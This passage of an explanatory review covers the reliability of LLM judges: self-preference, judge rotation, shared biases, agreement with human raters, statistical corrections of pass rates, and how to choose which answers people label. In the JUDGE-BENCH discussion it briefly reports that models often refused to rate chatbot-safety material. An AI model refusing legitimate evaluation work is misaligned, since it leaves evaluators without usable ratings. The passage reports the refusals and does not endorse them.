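Claude's offset for itself, +0.412 before rounding, is large on a five-point scale, but Claude's first place doesn't depend on it, because GPT-5.2, Gemini and Llama also ranked Claude first. Gemini gave Claude 4.72 and no other model more than 3.95, so part of the offset may come from qualities that an unrelated judge also rewards. On MT-Bench, Claude scored itself slightly below the panel average.

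Qwen 2.5 7B scored itself joint first on MT-Bench, although the panel ranked it last. Zhu and colleagues consider this consistent with self-preference. But Qwen's scores for all five models were within 0.15 points of each other, so it may have been unable to tell them apart.

CyclicJudge shuffles the prompts and gives each one to the next judge in turn. Suppose three judges have offsets of +0.5, 0 and −0.5 for a model. If each scores 100 of 300 answers, the offsets add up to +50, 0 and −50 points and cancel. This takes 300 judgments, the same as with a single judge. Without shuffling, one judge might get all the mathematics questions. Using five judgments per MT-Bench prompt, Zhu and colleagues measured how often each method's top-ranked model differed from the one ranked first in the full panel data.

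| Method | Different model in first place |
|---|---|
| One judge for everything | 51.3% |
| A random judge for each answer | 32.8% |
| All five judges on one answer | 27.2% |
| Rotation, with a new answer for each judge | 20.0% |

With 50 judgments per prompt, rotation picked a different winner from the panel 0.2% of the time, while a single judge still did so about half the time. Rotation works better than having all five judges score one answer because the same five judgments cover five different answers. On MindEval, all three methods that used several judges always picked the panel's winner.

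But rotation only reproduces the panel's average, which includes the scores each model gives itself. On MindEval, Claude leads GPT-5.2 by 0.50 points with all five judges, but by only 0.26 without Claude as a judge. Excluding related judges from each model's panel would avoid this, but then different judges would score different models, and differences in how harshly they score would no longer cancel out when the models are compared.

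### Tastes that all the judges share

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that rotating judges, like taking a jury's majority vote, does not remove biases that the judges share. Their offsets measure only how far a judge's scores are from the panel's, so a bias common to all five judges becomes part of what the method treats as the model's true average. The preference for formatting that Soumik measured is probably one such bias.

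Pombal and colleagues found direct evidence that judges share errors. They looked at criteria that every model's answer had failed, where the only correct verdict is "not met". If the judges' mistakes were independent, their verdicts would agree only by chance, and Krippendorff's alpha would be near 0. It was 0.31 on IFEval and 0.15 on LiveCodeBench, so the judges tended to pass the same failed answers.

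*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports another shared bias. Judges' ratings of how models behaved tended to match the models' descriptions of themselves, while human ratings of the same samples did not. The judges' verbosity ratings also closely followed length (a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people). People seem to have distinguished long answers from wordy ones more often.

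## Checking a judge against people and correcting its score

LLM judges can share a taste, so evaluators usually check them against people. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, did this on an unusually wide range of tasks. Their collection, JUDGE-BENCH, combines 20 datasets of human ratings covering over 70,000 items. Eleven models rated the same items, following the human raters' original instructions where available.

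The table shows Cohen's kappa between three of the models and the human raters on some of the tasks. The last column shows how well a single rater agreed with the group's combined verdict, where the data allowed it.

| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 | Mixtral-8x22B | One person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which answer follows the instruction, ordinary pairs | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.72 | |
| The same, with a deceptively attractive wrong answer | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.20 | |
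| Whether a summary is true to its source | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Whether a sentence is acceptable English | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.54 | |
| Medical safety | 0.01 | −0.03 | −0.02 | |
| Safety of a chatbot conversation | −0.24 | −0.12 | −0.16 | 0.27 |

GPT-4o judged summaries almost as well as a person did, but on the safety of conversations it agreed with people less than chance would predict. Models often refused to rate such material or gave an explanation instead, and the researchers replaced unusable replies with random ratings. Random ratings pull kappa towards zero (chance agreement), not below it, so the models probably also applied a different standard from the human raters. The human raters hardly agreed among themselves either.

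A judge's agreement with people can drop sharply even when the task stays the same. Gemini 1.5's agreement fell from 0.79 to 0.29 when the wrong answers became more attractive. On graded scales, GPT-4o's ratings of English-to-German translations had a rank correlation with human ratings of 0.63 on data from a 2020 competition and 0.22 on data from the 2023 one. No model was best at judging every property, and all of them did poorly at judging how engaging a text was.

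On graded scales, every model agreed more with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely on surface features, as models do, but the two groups rated different datasets, so differences in the material may explain some of the gap. The models also agreed with people more about human writing than about machine-generated text, which is what benchmarks contain. Agreement in one study is therefore a poor guide to agreement on another task, and Bavaresco and colleagues recommend testing a judge against human ratings of the task it will be used for.

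### Correcting a pass rate

Suppose a judge marks thousands of answers as pass or fail, and people label a small sample of them as good or bad. The sample reveals two properties of the judge. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that it passes, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails. The judge's pass rate combines good answers that it rightly passed with bad ones that it missed:

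observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the judge passes good and bad answers at the same rate. Its verdicts then contain no information about quality, and the formula divides by zero.

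In an invented example, a judge passes 70% of model A's answers and 72% of model B's. Its sensitivity is 0.9 for both. Its specificity is 0.7 for model A but only 0.5 for model B, because B's polished writing hides its errors. The corrected rates are

- Model A: (0.70 + 0.7 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.40 ÷ 0.60, or about 67%
- Model B: (0.72 + 0.5 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.5 − 1) = 0.22 ÷ 0.40, or 55%

| Out of 1,000 answers | Model A | Model B |
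|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 667 | 550 |
| Good answers that the judge passes | 600 | 495 |
| Bad answers that the judge passes | 100 | 225 |
| All answers that the judge passes | 700 | 720 |

Model B leads by 2 points before the correction and trails by 12 after it. If an evaluator had used a specificity of 0.6 for both models, the corrected rates would have been 60% for A and 64% for B, and B would still have led. Shared error rates can't change the order of two models, because the corrected rate always rises with the observed one. People therefore need to label answers from every model in the comparison.

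Dorner, Nastl and Hardt show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2024, presented at ICLR 2025) that even a judge that agrees with the correct verdicts 85% of the time can overrate one model by 15 points and underrate another by 15. Without further assumptions, its ranking is reliable only for models more than 30 points apart. To reliably rank models 2 points apart, a judge would need more than 99% agreement.

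They also describe a case where the ranking reverses completely. In it, the judge's answers to a set of yes-or-no questions serve as the answer key. Every model tested is right wherever the judge is right, and also on some questions that the judge gets wrong. Each of those extra correct answers disagrees with the key, so the best model gets the lowest score. Real models don't fit this pattern so neatly, but the ranking of ten leading models still changed a great deal when Llama 3 70B's answers replaced the key of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, even though Llama was right on 79% of the questions.

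Low specificity is common. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from the National University of Singapore, tested 14 judges and found that they recognised valid feedback over 96% of the time but accepted invalid feedback far too often. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* compares several corrections. A majority vote reduced the largest error from 17.6% to 14.8%. Rejecting an output when at least four of the 14 judges objected reduced it to 2.8%, and a regression that estimated each judge's bias from human labels reduced it to 1.2%.

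The regression needed labels for only five models' outputs, which took about 200 hours of work. But AICET's method assumes that the judges treat a new model much as they treated those five. A model like B, whose errors are unusually hard to spot, could still score too high. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) partly addresses this by allowing a judge's error rates to differ between kinds of output.

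### How many human labels a judge can save

The correction formula uses labels inefficiently. Suppose people label 200 of model B's answers, chosen at random, and the judge scores many thousands. If the evaluator uses the labels only to estimate sensitivity and specificity, the corrected rate has a standard error of about 7 points. Ignoring the judge and counting the good answers among the 200 gives a standard error of 3.5 points. The formula is therefore more useful for understanding how a judge's errors distort a score than for estimating the rate from a small sample.

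Dorner and colleagues examine a better method, called prediction-powered inference:

corrected rate = judge's pass rate on the unlabelled answers + (people's pass rate − judge's pass rate) on the labelled answers

If the judge passes 73% of the 200 labelled answers and people pass 56%, the judge's pass rate is 17 points too high. Subtracting 17 points from its 72% pass rate on the remaining answers gives a corrected rate of 55%. A refined version of this correction gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are uninformative, so in theory the resulting estimate is never less precise than one based on the human labels alone.

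The possible saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. Even with unlimited judgments, the judge can make each human label worth at most

1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

labels. For model B, this comes to 1.24, so 200 labels are worth about 250.

Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most a factor of two when its agreement with the true verdicts is at least 50% but no higher than the true score of the model being evaluated. For example, if the model is right 95% of the time and the judge agrees with the true verdicts 94% of the time, an evaluator who would need 1,000 human labels without the judge still needs at least 500 with it.

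The result applies to pass-or-fail scores, labels for a random sample and methods that are correct on average. It is most informative when judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. If judging is easier, the judge can be more accurate than the model it judges and reduce the number of labels needed by more. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could reduce that number by up to a factor of four. Checking whether a medical reply advises calling an ambulance is easier than deciding whether the patient needs one, so rubrics may allow larger reductions, at least for measuring whether answers meet the rubric.

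In tests on MMLU, the factor stayed below two except when the best models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as judge, it approached two for some models but never reached it. Letting the judge express uncertainty instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict raised the factor, but not above two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

The limit matters most for new models, which may be better than any available judge. Using a new model to judge itself doesn't avoid the limit, because the proof also covers a judge and a model that are equally accurate. Better judges will reduce the number of human labels needed to evaluate older and smaller models, but a developer releasing the strongest model yet will still need nearly as many as before, or about half as many at best.

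For pairwise benchmarks, the model's score is its win rate, which is often lower than the judge's agreement with people. The proof of the factor of two doesn't apply in those cases, but the formula for the saving still does. If a model wins half its comparisons and the judge errs equally often in both directions, ρ is twice the agreement rate minus 1. With 70% agreement, roughly what GPT-4 achieved on MT-Bench when two models were close in strength, ρ is 0.4 and each human vote is worth 1.19 votes. A judge would have to agree with people on more than 85% of comparisons to save half the votes.

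### When more than one verdict is reasonable

These corrections assume that every answer has one true verdict, but often it doesn't. A criterion such as "explains the risks clearly" may be met for a nurse but not for a frightened patient. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases where a single rater can consider several ratings correct. This differs from ordinary disagreement, where each rater is sure of a different verdict.

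Most studies make raters pick one option, which Guerdan and colleagues call forced choice. The alternative is a response set, in which raters mark every option they consider reasonable. The next table shows invented verdicts from 100 raters on two replies.

| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Only "met" is reasonable | 70 | 30 |
| Both are reasonable, but would pick "met" if forced | 0 | 40 |
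| Only "not met" is reasonable | 30 | 30 |
| Forced choice: "met" | 70 | 70 |
| Consider "not met" reasonable | 30 | 70 |

Forced choice gives both replies the same result. But a cautious hospital might reject any reply that most raters could reasonably fail, so it would accept the first and reject the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices alone can't reveal the underlying response sets, unless the task specifies what raters should choose when several options seem right.

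The same problem can make a good judge look bad. If a judge also considers both verdicts on the second reply reasonable but picks "not met" when forced to choose, it will seem to disagree with the 40 raters who share its view. Judges resolve such cases differently. When a judge gave a summary the unfavourable rating for fluency, the chance that it would also accept the favourable one ranged from 0.10 to 0.53 across judges.

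Guerdan and colleagues tested eight models as judges on 11 rating tasks. They ranked the judges by standard measures of agreement, then by how well each would serve a practical purpose, such as deciding which outputs to block. On a task about toxic comments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed best with people's forced choices, while Mistral Small came seventh. Mistral Small ranked first when the measure was the blocking decisions that followed from response sets, and Claude's blocking decisions were 30% less consistent with those of people.

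However, the existing datasets contained only people's forced choices, so the researchers had to assume how often people would have accepted a second option. They varied this rate over the range they had measured for the judges. The experiment shows how badly standard testing can go wrong if people fall within that range, but not how often it does. When few ratings were ambiguous, the best standard measure, which compares whole distributions of ratings, picked judges nearly as well as response sets did. Measures based on the majority verdict did worse even then.

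The simplest remedy is to add an option such as "maybe" or "tie" and say exactly when to use it. If that isn't possible, Guerdan and colleagues recommend collecting response sets, in which raters select every option they find acceptable, and comparing the share of raters who accept each option with how often the judge accepts it across repeated ratings. If forced choices already exist, collecting both forced choices and response sets for about 100 items gives nearly the same benefit as collecting response sets for every item. If only forced choices are available, the researchers recommend comparing the whole distribution of ratings instead of the majority verdict.

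Raters may find response sets more tiring, and the method covers only fixed options, not scores from 1 to 100. The evaluator also has to decide how to treat an answer that is acceptable under one reading and unacceptable under another. That decision could change many scores on HealthBench, since two physicians disagreed about roughly a quarter of the criteria in its Japanese adaptation.

### Choosing which answers people should label

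Most evaluators randomly choose which answers people will label. With only ten or twenty labels, a judge can easily look much better or worse than it is by chance. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) uses other language models to avoid unrepresentative samples.

The method first has the judge and several other models score every answer, which is cheap, and calculates how well the judge agrees with the other models overall. A program then draws 20 random samples of the size the labeling budget allows and keeps the one in which that agreement is closest to the overall figure. For example, if the judge's overall correlation with the other models is 0.60 and three of the samples give 0.35, 0.58 and 0.81, the sample with 0.58 would be chosen over the other two. People label only the sample that is kept, and their agreement with the judge on it becomes the estimate for the full set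 of answers.

Unell and colleagues tested this with five judges, 15 sets of human ratings and samples of 5 to 50 answers. On average, the estimates were 18.7% closer to the true agreement than with random sampling, and reaching the same precision took 32.5% fewer labels. For one set of medical texts, 25 labels were as good as 50 from random sampling. At five minutes per label and $500 an hour for a specialist, needing 25 fewer labels saves $1,041.67.

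The benefit is much less certain for a team that runs the procedure once. When errors were averaged over 40 repetitions, Metric Match had a smaller error than random sampling in 83.8% of comparisons, but in a single repetition it did so only 53.8% of the time. With 50 labels, it had the smaller error about half the time, and slightly less often than that for two of the four agreement measures. Metric Match probably helps mainly by avoiding the occasional very bad sample, since it lowers the average error by more than these percentages suggest.

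Metric Match assumes that a sample that misrepresents the judge's agreement with other models will also misrepresent its agreement with people. Unell and colleagues think this assumption failed on the datasets where Metric Match did worse than random sampling. The assumption seems least safe when all the models share a taste that people lack, because the other models' scores then can't show which answers people would rate differently. Metric Match estimates only how well the judge agrees with people, so the evaluator still has to correct the judge's scores.

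### Google's advice on auditing

In October 2026 Google published advice for organisations that use LLM judges, as Lagonsin (2026) reported in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*. The advice is to run the judge several times on the same output to see whether its scores are stable, compare its verdicts with those of human experts, and use more than one judge.

To compare a judge with experts, Google recommends a measure that corrects for chance, such as Cohen's kappa. Otherwise a lenient judge, like those AICET tested, could look accurate simply because most of the test answers are valid. But a single kappa for all models would not show whether a judge is more lenient towards one model than another, so evaluators should also calculate the judge's error rates for each model.

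Google also suggests giving each criterion, such as accuracy or tone, to a separate judge, so that good formatting doesn't raise the score for accuracy. That would avoid one weakness of Feuer and colleagues' experiment on Arena-Hard, where each judge rated five qualities in a single reply. At least two different models should score the same output, and growing disagreement between them would be a sign that a judge has become less reliable.

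Stable scores and agreement between models are easy to monitor, but they can't reveal a consistent error, such as overrating polished answers, if other judges share it. Only comparison with experts can detect such an error, provided the experts don't make it too.

### When the raters share the judge's taste

Every correction in this section treats the human labels as the truth. In the earlier example, careful raters found that 450 of model B's 1,000 answers were bad. Suppose less careful raters are misled by B's polish and pass 150 of those 450, all of which the judge also passed. They count 700 good answers, so B's corrected rate rises from 55% to 70%. If the same raters catch all of model A's errors, A stays at 67% and B ranks first again.

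The judge also looks more reliable when checked against these less careful raters. It agrees with them on 87% of B's answers, compared with 72% for the careful raters, because they make some of the same mistakes as the judge. Collecting more labels from these raters would make the wrong figure more precise without correcting it. Bavaresco and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own study, where people and models may agree because they have similar biases. They suggest that evaluators may need to check the human raters too.

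Inconsistency among raters is a less serious problem than a shared preference for confident or well-formatted answers. If inconsistent verdicts are random errors, they largely cancel out over many labels, but the effect of a shared preference does not. When Feng and colleagues had people compare similar answers, about a third of the people's verdicts on the hardest pairs were inconsistent, as were nearly a quarter of the best LLM judges' verdicts.

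Dorner and colleagues point out that their results apply to poorly instructed crowdworkers as much as to LLM judges. An evaluator could treat a crowd's votes as a cheap proxy and correct them with a smaller number of careful expert labels. For factual answers, the experts need enough time and sources to check the claims. Evaluators can also plant known errors in some answers to measure how many the raters catch. In a short story, the only errors they can plant are slips in language or continuity, so even a perfectly corrected score can only estimate what one group of readers would have preferred.
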